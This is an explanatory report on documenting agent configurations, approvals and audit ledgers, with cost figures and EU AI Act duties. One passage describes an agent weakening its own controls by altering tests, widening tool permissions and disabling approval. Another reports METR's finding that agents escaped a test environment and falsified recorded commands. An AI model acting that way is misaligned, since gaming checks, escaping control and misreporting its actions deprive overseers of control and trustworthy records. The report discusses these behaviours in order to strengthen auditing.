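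These results show that the software follows its own rules. The same study produced the rules, the scenarios and the expected answers, and no outside expert checked which items a change really affected. ACM reduced the number of items left to inspect by 62% to 85%, but nobody measured whether reviewers worked faster or found more faults. The study didn't cover large companies' systems, swarms of agents or configurations with thousands of items.

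The adapters recorded that a branch existed but not the condition for taking it, so the translation can omit thresholds. In the refund system, the map would show that a draft leads either to payment or back to the worker, but it would omit the rule "0.7 or above" unless the shop entered it as an item. The reported coverage of items, links and branches was still 100% for every toolkit. That figure counts items that the adapter had to declare because it couldn't extract them, including all five items in the example where OpenAI agents hand work to each other.

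### The value of a threshold and its origin

A common description lets a buyer or auditor compare products, and a dependency graph helps a team find what an edit to its own system would affect. The table shows what each proposal would record about the value of 0.7 in force on 3 March.

| Question | Common description | ACM |
|---|---|---|
| What was the value? | In the record made at the start of the run | In a revision, if the threshold is an item |
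| Did the library supply it? | No required field | Only if the shop adds a property or a link |
| Who changed it during the run? | In the record of material changes | In the run's events, if the software captures them |
| What else depends on it? | Not traced | Found by following the links |

Gertler and colleagues' format does record some origins, including the sources of standing instructions. It also records the order in which those instructions load and the order of precedence among permission rules. For checks on the output, it records what the checks are, what triggers them and who or what verifies the result, but not where a number came from. If somebody changes a value during a run, the format also records who requested the change and its authorisation. The record is therefore more informative about values that people changed than about defaults that nobody touched.

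When an adapter imports a configuration into ACM, it uses each item's "provenance" field to point to the toolkit object it made the item from. For the threshold, that might be the payment check in the shop's own program. The auditor would learn where ACM found the 0.7, but not that the grading library had supplied it. If an upgrade raised the default to 0.75, a new import could record a second revision without showing that the library caused the change.

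Some existing software records both a setting's value and its source. Di Bernardo and colleagues store a source with every parameter. According to OpenAI's *codex-core config loader*, the part of the coding agent Codex that combines its settings produces the effective configuration, the layer that supplied each value, and a fingerprint of each layer's version. The named layers are the user's settings, session overrides and settings that an organisation manages. Built-in defaults aren't among them, so a tool that saved this output would also need a label for values that no layer had set. The shop could add the same information to its start record as one extra column.

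### Secrecy, stale descriptions and detail

Vendors may object that describing their scaffolds gives away trade secrets. Gertler and colleagues reply that the public version can replace source code and private prompts with hashes, as long as the vendor keeps the originals and lets authorised people check them. They cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that a US executive order formalised, as evidence that partial disclosure can be useful.

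A hash hides a long prompt well but doesn't hide a short value. If a vendor publishes the hash of a threshold with two decimal places, a competitor can hash all 101 values from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches. To prevent this, the vendor would have to hash the threshold together with secret random text.

Vendors also need a reason to take part. The proposal relies mainly on leaderboards requiring disclosure for entry and large buyers requiring it for purchase. United Nations University also recommends procurement criteria, and warns that institutions with fewer resources may depend on hosted agents that are hard to inspect, modify or replace. A small refund shop can't dictate terms to a model provider, so it would probably benefit only if bigger customers had already required disclosure.

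A description maintained by hand soon goes out of date. Generating it from the configuration as part of each release fixes this, but the description can still be wrong if it uses the wrong files. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex loads a project's settings only if the user has marked the project as trusted. Two people with identical files can therefore be running different settings, and only a record made when the run starts will show the difference.

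If the format copied every product's full list of settings, nobody could compare two products. Gertler and colleagues therefore propose 15 mandatory fields, to which an industry can add its own profile. A profile for payment systems could require a record of every threshold for releasing money, with its source. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* describes a narrower format, AgentRiskBOM, which covers changes in permissions, tools, memory access and approval policies. It would help a reviewer who wants to know what an agent is allowed to do, but a payment threshold could change without appearing in it.

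### Agents that edit their own configuration

Some coding agents now write parts of their own scaffold. Gertler and colleagues describe how a series of edits could weaken control over an agent. The agent first changes a test so that incomplete work passes, then gives a new tool permission to write files, and finally turns off the approval requirement for that tool. Each edit might look harmless to someone who reviewed it on its own. A list of material changes would show all three together, provided the agent couldn't leave one out.

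An agent that can turn off an approval step may also be able to keep that change out of a record its own software generates. The proposal therefore calls for a recorder outside the agent's reach that logs each change where it takes effect, and for comparing the record with independent observations of the configuration. Any part of the configuration that the recorder can't observe must be declared. Even a record in protected storage may not match what the agent did. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. It found that agents had shared ways to make the recorded command differ from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands falsified in this way, all on a small scale.

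ACM handles a narrower set of cases. Its tests included agents created during a run and undeclared changes, but Quessadda-Vial says the model doesn't yet cover self-modifying strategies or continual learning, among other things. Fixed revisions suit edits made one at a time and reviewed before they take effect. An agent that rewrites its instructions every few minutes would create a long series of revisions, most of which would take effect before anyone had looked at them.

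A team can avoid much of this difficulty by letting the agent propose changes without applying them. When Di Bernardo and colleagues develop Brieflow-auto's scaffold, the agent picks records from earlier runs, describes a reproducible problem and suggests one small change. A script runs the old and new scaffolds on the same records, and if the change passes, a maintainer reviews it. At the refund shop, an agent could suggest a threshold of 0.65 this way, and the test results would be ready before any claim was paid under it.

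## Recording who approved a change and why

Requiring a maintainer to review every change protects a system only if nobody can bypass the review. In May 2025, somebody at xAI changed the system prompt of its chatbot, Grok, without going through the company's review process. xAI later disclosed when the change happened and what it did, but not who made it or why, which an auditor also needs to know.

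### Two changes to Grok in 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok replies to users' posts from an account on the social network X. According to an xAI statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, an "unauthorized modification" was made to this account's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI promised to publish its prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing website, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two further promises: extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review, and a team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

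xAI had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources. Igor Babuschkin of xAI once described a change of this kind in a post that he later deleted. An employee thought it would help, he wrote, and made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". That is at least a reason, though it survives only because somebody took a screenshot.

Less than eight weeks after the May incident, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a 7 July update to code upstream of the Grok account brought back "deprecated instructions", which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI found the responsible lines through ablations, as Anthropic later did with Claude Code's prompt. One line told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically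 correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

| | May change | July change |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | An instruction in the prompt | Code that brought old instructions back into use |
| When | 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. | 7 July, about 11 p.m. |
| Who made it | Not given | Not given |
| Approval | The change bypassed the review | Not given |
| Reason | Not given | Not given |

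The checks xAI promised in May might not have caught the July change even if xAI had implemented all of them, because the change didn't require anyone to edit a prompt. An engineer may well have approved the code update without knowing that it would revive old instructions, much as the refund shop's engineer approved a library that came with a payment threshold. An approval is more useful if it covers the effective configuration, which for Grok would include the full text the model would receive.

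In a July letter on the U.S. Senate website (2025), a group of US lawmakers asked xAI which checks it had enacted since May and whether it had followed a different process for the May and July updates. If xAI had published its prompt changes with an approver and a reason for each, the lawmakers could have looked up much of this themselves.

### Whether the published prompts stayed current

The public copy of Grok's prompts was incomplete. Simon Willison searched its history for the line about people who are politically correct and didn't find it. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he noted that xAI was apparently updating the copy by hand and suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

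The public copy did contain a different line on the same theme. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". This line may have contributed to the outburst, and a reader of the published prompts could reasonably have blamed it. But the lines that xAI identified were not in the public copy, so a reader who trusted the public history would have missed them.

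xAI published the new prompt after the July incident, and its next few changes appeared promptly. Willison (2025) linked to one from mid-July that told Grok to rely on its own knowledge, and not on web searches, when users asked about its identity. The updates later stopped. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, gives December 2025 as the date of the last one, and it collected evidence until 3 June 2026. The public copy had therefore gone at least five months without a change. It could still have been accurate if xAI had left every prompt alone during that time, but this seems unlikely for a product under active development.

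The index lists only Anthropic and xAI as publishing the prompts of their deployed models. Willison (2026) says Anthropic is the only major laboratory that does so, perhaps because xAI had not updated its collection recently. Even Anthropic's record leaves out the descriptions of the tools available to the model.

### Reasons in commit messages

Most teams can already record why they changed a prompt in the commit message, the short note developers add when they save a change in Git. Git stores the author's name and the date automatically, but the developer has to write the reason.

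Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting in the Wild*, examined how often developers did so. They collected 1,262 prompt changes from 243 open-source projects, up to August 2024. Each project had at least 50 stars (a measure of popularity on GitHub), ten contributors and six months of active development, so these were not abandoned experiments. The abstract reports that developers documented only 21.9% of the prompt changes, but the underlying count is of commit messages, and one commit can contain several changes:

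- The dataset had 931 commit messages.
- Of these, 204 mentioned a prompt change, which is the 21.9%.
- Of the 204, 142 were as general as "Update prompts" or "Tweak prompts".
- The other 62, or 6.7% of all the messages, said something specific.

Even the 62 specific messages don't all give a reason, because a message counted as specific if it described either the change or its purpose. For example, "Fix context position in Llama2 QA prompt" describes what the developer did but not what had gone wrong.

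The study may understate how much developers explained. A language model searched for the messages that mentioned prompts and may have missed some. About 60% of the commits added a feature, and a message about the feature can explain the new prompt without using the word "prompt". Reasons may also be in discussion threads, which the study didn't cover. The figures are more than two years old. Still, an auditor who relied on commit messages alone would usually have learned who changed a prompt and when, but not why.

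In one of the study's examples, a developer changed a prompt to ask for code in chunks of 150 lines instead of 400, but the last line still read "Generate the next 400 lines". A later maintainer can see that the two numbers conflict. If the developer had given a reason in the commit message, such as that long chunks were getting cut off, the maintainer would also know which number to keep.

Checking whether a change did what its author intended was even harder. Tafreshipour and colleagues found runnable test cases or example inputs in only seven of 101 projects with documented prompt changes.

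### An audit ledger for changes and decisions

A commit message is optional, and somebody who bypasses the review can simply leave it blank. Ojewale and colleagues propose a stricter record, an audit ledger that stores people's decisions in the same sequence as technical events. They distinguish three kinds of decision:

| Entry | Meaning | Example from the refund system |
|---|---|---|
| Technical event | Something that the software did or that happened to it | A batch of claims starts with a threshold of 0.6 |
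| Approval | Somebody allows a change | A manager accepts a new grading prompt |
| Waiver | Somebody allows an exception, limited in time or scope | The lower threshold may apply for one evening |
| Attestation | Somebody states that a condition is met | An engineer confirms that the tests covered forbidden claims |

Every entry has an identifier, a time, the system, the actor, the type of event, a field for details, two hashes, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. A signature is optional. Entries for decisions also include an owner, a rationale, any conditions, and references to evidence such as a test report. If somebody approves a prompt for use in one country only, the entry lists that restriction as a condition.

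The ledger has three layers. The capture layer uses small pieces of code to send an event whenever something relevant happens, plus a command that prompts a person for the owner and rationale of a decision. The store layer adds each event to the end of the record and never overwrites an old one. The use layer lets auditors check that the record is intact, filter it by model or deployment, and export part of it as evidence. Each export can become an entry too, so a reviewer can later see who looked at what.

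An industry can add rules to this core. One of the paper's examples requires every deployment to have an earlier approval that covers it. Under such a rule, a change like the one in May 2025 would appear as a deployment without an approval, and software could raise an alarm within minutes. This works only if the deployment system sends the event even when someone skips the review process.

The refund threshold could easily go unrecorded in this ledger. Ojewale and colleagues define an event for a changed setting, but nobody at the shop changed anything when 0.7 took effect. They also write that the aim is not to preserve "every low-level knob", and a team that had never noticed its threshold might treat it as one. To record the threshold, the shop would have to add its effective configuration to the details of each deployment event.

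Ojewale and colleagues wrote a small Python library to show that the design is practical. They leave to future research how auditors would use such a ledger and whether its existence would change how developers behave.

### A chain of three entries

A ledger is useful as evidence only if people can't quietly rewrite it. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which every entry contains the hash of the one before:

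hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

H is a hash function. The Python library uses SHA-256, which always produces 64 characters. The first entry has no predecessor, so it uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead.

Suppose the refund shop had kept such a ledger in the week of the Friday batch, and a manager had approved the lower threshold. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

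| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Live server starts with threshold 0.7 from library 2.3; no approver | GENESIS | 4c1a |
| 2 | Waiver: threshold 0.6 on Friday evening for claims up to $20; manager; to clear a backlog | 4c1a | 9f27 |
| 3 | Friday batch starts with threshold 0.6 | 9f27 | b803 |

On Monday the manager learns that the batch also paid claims of up to $200, and decides to make the waiver fit. Hiding the edit takes three steps:

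1. The manager changes $20 to $200 in entry 2. An auditor who recalculates the hash of entry 2 now gets 51de, but the ledger still has 9f27, so the check fails at entry 2.
2. The manager replaces 9f27 with 51de. Entry 2 is now consistent, but entry 3 still gives 9f27 as the previous hash, so the check fails at entry 3.
3. The manager puts 51de into entry 3 and recalculates its own hash, which changes from b803 to 7a60. Every link now matches, and the check passes.

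In a ledger with a million entries, the third step would mean recalculating everything after the edit, but a short script can do that. A bare chain therefore exposes a careless edit, or one by somebody who can't write to the rest of the file, but it doesn't stop a writer who can rebuild the whole chain. The forgery fails only if somebody else has kept a copy of b803.

Someone can also delete entries from the end of the chain without breaking it. If the manager deletes entry 3, the first two entries still form a valid chain, and the ledger contains no sign that the batch ever ran. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain reveals whether anyone has truncated the record, but this is true of an entry missing from the middle, not from the end. To detect a deletion at the end, an auditor needs the last hash or the number of entries from another source.

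Git has the same weakness, because each commit contains the hash of its predecessor and the person who makes the commit can choose its date. Willison used this openly to study Anthropic's published prompts. He had Claude Code turn the page into a Git history with invented commit dates, so that he could browse the changes between versions. A tidy Git history therefore doesn't prove when the changes in it were made.

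### Signatures and outside timestamps

A signer uses a secret key to sign an entry, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Suppose the manager signed the waiver (entry 2) and the payment software signed the start of the batch (entry 3). The manager can edit entry 2 and re-sign it. But entry 3 contains the hash of entry 2, so it has to change too, and the manager can't re-sign it without the payment software's key. The more independent signers a ledger has, the harder it is for one of them to rebuild it. This protection disappears if the manager administers a server that holds all the keys.

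Signatures don't prove when somebody signed. A manager who forgot to approve a change in March could write the approval in September, date it March and give it a valid signature. An outside timestamp prevents this. The shop sends the latest hash to an independent service every night, and the service returns a signed statement that the hash existed at that time. If the service received b803 on Friday night, a chain that ends in 7a60 can't be the chain the shop had then. The manager could still rewrite entries made since the last timestamp, so the interval between timestamps should be short for a system that pays out money.

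A dishonest organization could also keep two chains, have both timestamped, and show the auditor the more flattering one. An append-only log that outsiders can inspect makes this harder, because both chains would be visible there.

*NovaFabric* uses all three protections and distinguishes what each one proves. Its verifier can report that a record is intact but not trusted, for example because it can't identify the signer. It also supports two-person approval, in which one person proposes a change and another accepts it. Both people's keys must trace back to a list or authority that the operator controls. Without this requirement, one employee could create two keys and appear as two people.

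### What an intact ledger can still leave out

A sound chain establishes the order of events but not their causes. xAI had reason to suspect the 7 July update because the trouble began the next morning, but the company needed experiments to find out which lines were responsible. If a provider had updated a model on the same night, the order alone could have misled the investigators.

An approval may also be a formality. The entry looks the same whether the manager spent an afternoon testing a threshold or approved it without checking. An auditor can look for signs of this in the rest of the ledger. If a manager accepted 300 changes in a row, most within ten seconds and without reference to any test, the approvals are weak evidence that the changes were sound. Requiring a reason helps only a little, because people can enter something uninformative such as "as discussed".

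The chain connects only the entries that exist, so an event that nobody captured doesn't break any link. If the command that starts a batch doesn't send an event, a threshold typed into it never reaches the ledger, and every hash will still match. Some recorders allow such gaps by design. By default, an error inside NovaFabric doesn't stop the agent, which is sensible for a research project but questionable for a system that pays refunds. The shop might prefer to hold a payment until its entry is in the ledger, although this would add some delay.

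Comparing the ledger with an independent source can reveal some of these gaps. If the bank statement for Friday has 412 refunds and the ledger has 409, three refunds are missing from the ledger, even if the chain is sound. Gertler and colleagues suggest similar checks inside the system. A record made at startup would identify the recorder and the initial configuration, and later checks of the sequence would expose missing entries. The recorder would also have to report its own failures, so that an auditor could tell whether an hour without entries had no activity or the recorder wasn't working.

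All of this assumes that the recorder receives a true account. In the July 2026 incident that METR investigated, some agent records did not match what the agents had run, and a hash chain would have preserved those false entries. That is another reason to keep agents from writing to the records. At the refund shop, the payment service would record the amount, the score and the threshold as it sent the money, and the worker agent would not have permission to write to the ledger. The manager who signs waivers shouldn't be able to edit it either.

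## What recording costs

If the refund shop's payment service has to write a ledger entry before it sends any money, the customer waits longer, though in published tests the delay was usually a few milliseconds or less. Storage is cheap unless the shop saves everything its models read. People's time and the risk of holding customers' data are probably bigger burdens, but researchers have hardly measured either.

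### Added time

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, tested a recorder that checks whether an agent has permission for an action, signs a record of the action and protects the record against later changes. They timed three workloads 1,000 times each on one computer and compared the results with direct tool calls. The last column is a separate calculation that adds an assumed 2 seconds of model time to both sides of the comparison.

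| Workload | Without recorder | With recorder | Overhead | Overhead with model time (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 4.1 ms | 6.8 ms | 65.9% | 0.13% |
| Five-step pipeline | 18.4 ms | 20.9 ms | 13.6% | 0.12% |
| 50 actions in parallel | 61.2 ms | 63.9 ms | 4.4% | 0.13% |

The recorder added 2.5 to 2.7 milliseconds every time. The percentages differ because the workloads take different lengths of time, and none of the workloads includes a language model. A real agent has to wait for a model before it can call a tool. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) puts a typical model call at 100 to 1,000 milliseconds and reports that its own system took about 0.2 milliseconds to write a signed record. Adding even a 100-millisecond model call would reduce the 65.9% to 2.6%, so a percentage means little unless its baseline includes the model's response time.

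*ProvLight* (2023), a study of provenance capture on small devices, found that relative overhead depended mainly on how long each task ran and how much data the recorder captured for it. Running 100 tasks instead of 10 made no significant difference.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports tests of a recorder that saves each tool call with its policy check, approval and effects. In synthetic workloads of up to 10,000 calls, the median record took 48 microseconds (millionths of a second), compared with 20 for a plain text log. About one record in a hundred took some 30,000 microseconds because the recorder then signed a fingerprint of the whole batch for publication on a blockchain. These slow records raised the average to roughly 350 microseconds. Bindschaedler and colleagues expect a live system to submit the signed fingerprint in the background. In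 a replay of 38 real events from a coding agent, the full recorder added about 14 microseconds to the plain log's 2.4.

Publication can cost more than computing. At the assumed fees, publishing fingerprints for 100,000 events cost $2.30 on a secondary network built on the Ethereum blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

Two studies recorded complete agent systems, including the language models. In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced eight agent applications with OpenTelemetry and called the added delay negligible. In *Exploring the Genesis Platform Capabilities to Accelerate Scientific Discovery in OPAL*, Rosendo, Souza and colleagues (2026) used Flowcept, the system behind PROV-AGENT, in a 40-day plant experiment at Oak Ridge. Flowcept recorded every agent decision, model exchange and computing job, and added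 less than 1% to the running time. The requests ranged from greetings that took under a second to analyses that waited up to two hours for the supercomputer. The paper doesn't give separate figures for short requests, where the percentage may well be higher.

*Towards Lightweight Data Integration using Multi-workflow Provenance and Data Observability* (Souza, Skluzacek and colleagues, 2023) reports an older test of Flowcept that used no model. The test ran up to 100,000 dummy tasks, each of which slept for 1 or 30 seconds. The overhead was close to zero in most cases and reached 1.7% with the largest number of short tasks on the most processors. Flowcept keeps the delay low by buffering messages and having a separate process write them to the database. A crash could lose any messages still in the buffer. Rhodes and Kang's design avoids this by making an action wait until the recorder confirms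 the entry.

A team can't measure the overhead of recording on its own agent simply by timing the agent with and without it. XPerf ran a coding agent twice on identical requests with the same random seed, and the number of model calls per request differed by 12.9 on average, about three quarters of the typical number. A difference that large would hide an overhead of less than 1%. XPerf avoids the problem by replaying recorded runs.

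A small delay may also slow a run by more than the delay itself. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system of cooperating software agents. Runs took an average of 48 seconds longer, and the median increase was 14 seconds. The researchers attribute this to the delay spreading through later steps, but ordinary variation between runs may explain part of it. They didn't test delays of a few milliseconds.

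### Size of the records

In Rhodes and Kang's test, a run with eight events took 1.1 kilobytes after compression, and one with 25 events took 3.2 kilobytes. These sizes exclude the captured inputs, such as tool responses and retrieved documents, which could take ten to a hundred times as much space for an agent that reads long texts. One passage in the paper includes the inputs in the 1.1 kilobytes, but the table of results excludes them. Agent Flight Recorder's records took 512 bytes per event, compared with 272 for the plain log.

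The agent records that Masters and colleagues published show how much the size depends on the task:

| Dataset | What each run contains | Runs | Size per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | One question and its answer | 28,084 | 1.8 KB |
| tau-bench | A customer-service conversation with tool calls | 1,980 | 90.8 KB |
| MAESTRO | The timed steps of several cooperating agents | 1,056 | About 4 MB |

They kept no timings for producing these files.

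Traces can grow quickly because an agent usually sends the whole conversation back to the model with every call. Suppose an agent makes ten calls and each adds 5 kilobytes to the conversation. The last input is 50 kilobytes, but the ten inputs total 275. Saving each message once and referring to it by its hash takes only about 50. The format that Masters and colleagues propose similarly stores items over 64 kilobytes in separate files identified by their hashes.

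### A month of refund claims

The same method works for configurations. Assume that the shop handles 10,000 claims a day for 30 days, or 300,000 runs.

| What the shop saves for each run | Size per run | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Event records | 1.1 KB (from Rhodes and Kang's test) | 330 MB |
| Full inputs | 200 KB (assumed) | 60 GB |
| A copy of the configuration | 50 KB (assumed) | 15 GB |
| The hash of a configuration stored once | 32 bytes | 9.6 MB, plus the distinct configurations |

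If the shop used 20 different configurations during the month, again an assumption, they would add 1 megabyte. The last row would then total 10.6 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the space for 300,000 copies. The method has four steps:

1. When the program starts or reloads its settings, it lists every value in force with its source and approver, leaving out passwords and access keys.
2. It puts the list in a fixed order and calculates the hash. Without a fixed order, identical settings could produce different hashes.
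3. If the store has no configuration with that hash, the program saves this one.
4. Every claim's record gets the hash.

An auditor who looks up the claim of 3 March finds a hash that points to a stored record. The record lists a threshold of 0.7 and library 2.3 as the source, and its approver field is empty. Rhodes and Kang's system handles permissions the same way, storing one contract that many events refer to.

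The store needs a backup because a configuration can't be recovered from its hash. With 20 configurations in a month, each covers 15,000 claims on average, so if one 50-kilobyte file were lost, nobody might know which threshold applied to thousands of payments.

Storage prices are unlikely to limit what the shop keeps. At an assumed 2.5 cents per gigabyte per month, the 60 gigabytes of full inputs would cost $1.50 a month, and records as large as MAESTRO's would cost about $30. A commercial tracing service may charge much more, but the criteria themselves take up so little space that recording them is cheap at any plausible price, as long as they rarely change.

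### Prompts that change in every run

The saving disappears if the program assembles a new prompt for each run and treats it as part of the configuration. A prompt that contains the customer's name or the current time has a different hash for every claim. The store would then grow by one 50-kilobyte configuration per run, bringing the total back to 15 gigabytes.

The shop can avoid most of this by separating the fixed text from the parts that vary. If 46 of the 50 kilobytes are the same for every claim, the program can store them once and save only the other 4 kilobytes each time, which comes to 1.2 gigabytes a month. To reconstruct a prompt, the auditor then needs the exact version of the code that assembled it, including its rules for ordering the parts and shortening long ones. If the program also saves a hash of each finished prompt, which adds 32 bytes per run, the auditor can check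 that the reconstruction is correct.

This works less well for an agent that chooses its own context. Its prompt might contain search results, notes from earlier sessions and a summary written by another model. The shop can refer to a retrieved policy document by its version, but it would have to save the summary in full, because the model might write a different one if run again. If the agent also writes its own instructions, a complete record of the criteria could be almost as large as a log of all inputs, although the payment threshold and the retry limit would still be in the fixed part.

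### Developers' and reviewers' time

Recording tools are often easy to install. XPerf traces agents built with two popular frameworks without changes to their code, and other Python programs need one extra line for each tool. Flowcept's 2023 version needed two lines to observe a whole parallel-computing system. Seyedghorban and colleagues ask developers to mark a few boundaries, such as the start of a task or a message between agents. At Oak Ridge, all model calls pass through one gateway, so Rosendo and colleagues could record them without relying on each programmer to remember to do it.

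None of these papers measured how long the work took. A line count probably understates the work for evaluative criteria, because somebody first has to find the place in the shop's own code that compares 0.72 with 0.7. XPerf warns about code that may lack a marker only if it finds a gap of at least 20 milliseconds between recorded steps, and comparing two numbers takes far less time than that.

Writing down reasons also takes time, though no measurement of how much has turned up. If each reason takes five minutes and the shop makes 20 changes a month (both assumptions), the total is under two hours a month. The first inventory would take longer, about 18 hours at the same rate for a list as long as Brieflow-auto's 212 settings. For an inherited default, the accurate entry may be "reason unknown."

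Reviewers can't check every run, since 10,000 claims a day at one minute each would take 167 hours of work a day. They have to search, and the structure of the record determines how much they must read. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the policy check connected with it. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only the correct one. The researchers chose both the failures and the questions, so an investigator of a real incident may do less well. They also didn't time any reviewers.

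Rosendo and colleagues let users ask questions about the records in ordinary language, and a model turns each question into a database search. Users don't have to learn a query language, and answers take 3 to 10 seconds, but an auditor would still have to check that the search matched the question.

### Privacy and retention

The 60 gigabytes of full inputs would contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. Anyone who broke into the log could read them, and the shop would have to find and delete a customer's data when the customer had a right to that. Wang and colleagues list privacy-aware auditing as an open problem in their survey of agent provenance. No study cited here measured how often such logs leak or how much it costs to answer deletion requests.

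One precaution is to save less text. The tool by Seyedghorban and colleagues can record a short preview and a hash of a prompt instead of the whole prompt. But a lost prompt can't be recovered from its hash, and the preview may still contain a name. Agent Flight Recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

Encryption limits who can read the text that remains. Agent Flight Recorder derives a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then derives a separate key for each event from the batch key. The shop could give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the other 997 would stay unreadable.

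Deletion is harder in this design. Destroying one event's key has no effect while the batch key exists, because the software can regenerate it. The shop would have to destroy or replace the batch key and deal with the other events in the batch. Anyone who still holds the master secret could likewise regenerate the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave open whether destroying keys counts as deletion under data-protection law.

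Configurations rarely contain customers' data, although they name the employees who approved them. The shop can therefore store configurations separately from the inputs and keep them longer, subject to any legal retention period. If it deletes full inputs after 90 days, an auditor in September can still learn which threshold applied to the claim of 3 March and where that threshold came from, but can't rerun the claim.

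### What each way of logging can answer

The shop could log everything for every run, keep full logs for a random 1% of runs, or log only changes to the configuration. The choice affects which of the auditor's four questions the shop can answer later.

| Question | Everything, every run | Everything, 1% of runs | Changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| What value was in force? | Yes | For sampled runs; otherwise a guess | Yes, if the log starts with a full copy and misses no change |
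| Where did it come from? | Yes, if the program saves the source | The same, but only for sampled runs | Yes, if each entry gives the source |
| Who approved it, and why? | Only if somebody wrote it down | Only if somebody wrote it down | Yes, if each change requires an approver and a reason |
| Did it affect this outcome? | A rerun is possible if the model is still available | Almost never for a given claim; sometimes for overall rates | No, because the inputs are missing |

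Sampling suits questions about the system as a whole. A 1% sample gives 3,000 runs a month. If 5% of payments are wrong, that is enough to estimate the rate to within about 0.8 percentage points, provided someone can tell which payments were wrong. But the sample has a 99% chance of missing the claim of 3 March. It could also miss every run under a short-lived setting. If the Friday batch had 100 claims, the chance of sampling none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%.

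The shop also can't fill these gaps later by rerunning the claims, since identical requests can lead to very different runs. Keeping every run that ends in an error would help engineers, but it would miss a wrong payment at 0.72 because the software counts it as a success.

A log of changes gives the best chance of finding a reason, because somebody has to act each time a value changes. A log that starts empty will miss the 0.7 that the shop inherited on the first day, because that value never changed. The log also has to include library upgrades and start commands. Even a complete log can be ambiguous if two servers have different settings and the claim's record doesn't show which server handled the claim.

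Adding the configuration's hash to every claim removes that ambiguity and uses 9.6 megabytes a month. The shop could combine the hashes with a log of changes and keep full inputs only for a limited time, or only for large refunds. The auditor could then answer the first two questions for every claim, and the third wherever somebody had recorded a decision. The auditor couldn't answer the fourth for most small claims once their inputs were gone.

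## What the EU AI Act requires to be kept

The refund shop can largely decide how long to keep its records. The European Union's AI Act sets minimum periods for systems it classifies as high-risk, and paying refunds isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Once the rules apply, the company behind a high-risk system will have to keep much of what an auditor needs to know about a threshold, but the Act doesn't expressly require a record of where the threshold came from.

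### Which systems are high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or its purpose. The product rule covers safety components of goods, such as medical devices, for which other EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act already require an outside assessment. Annex III lists the purposes, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A system with a listed purpose may still be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, but the company must document that judgment.

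Most agent products fall outside both groups. Writing code, answering customers' questions and searching the web are not normally listed purposes. An agent that does these things can become high-risk if an employer uses it to rank job applicants.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, an employer that turns a general-purpose agent into an applicant-ranking system becomes a provider and takes on those duties.

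### When the duties start

None of the high-risk duties applied as of December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the purposes in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

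A system already on the market by then is exempt from the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Suppose a company starts selling an applicant-ranking system in November 2027, and a regulator asks in 2029 whether the design has changed. The company would need its 2027 configuration to prove that it hasn't, but the high-risk rules wouldn't have required the company to keep that configuration.

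### What the provider has to document

Under *Article 11*, a provider has to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and then keep it up to date. The minimum contents are in *Annex IV*, on the European Commission's website. Several items bear on evaluative criteria:

- the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made"
- the system's main classification choices, the goal it optimises, and how its parameters matter
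- the versions of relevant software, and any third-party tools the provider used, integrated or modified
- changes that the provider planned in advance, and relevant changes it made later
- test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible

The word "provenance" appears only once in Annex IV, in the item on training data. A provider therefore has to describe where its data came from but has no equivalent duty for its thresholds. The duty to give a rationale for key design choices is similar, and a cut-off that determines whose application a recruiter sees should surely count as such a choice.

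An inherited default could still be missing from the documentation, because a provider can't explain a value it never noticed. Annex IV doesn't require a full inventory of settings like the one in Brieflow-auto. Smaller companies may also use a simplified form, which the Omnibus requires the Commission to draw up.

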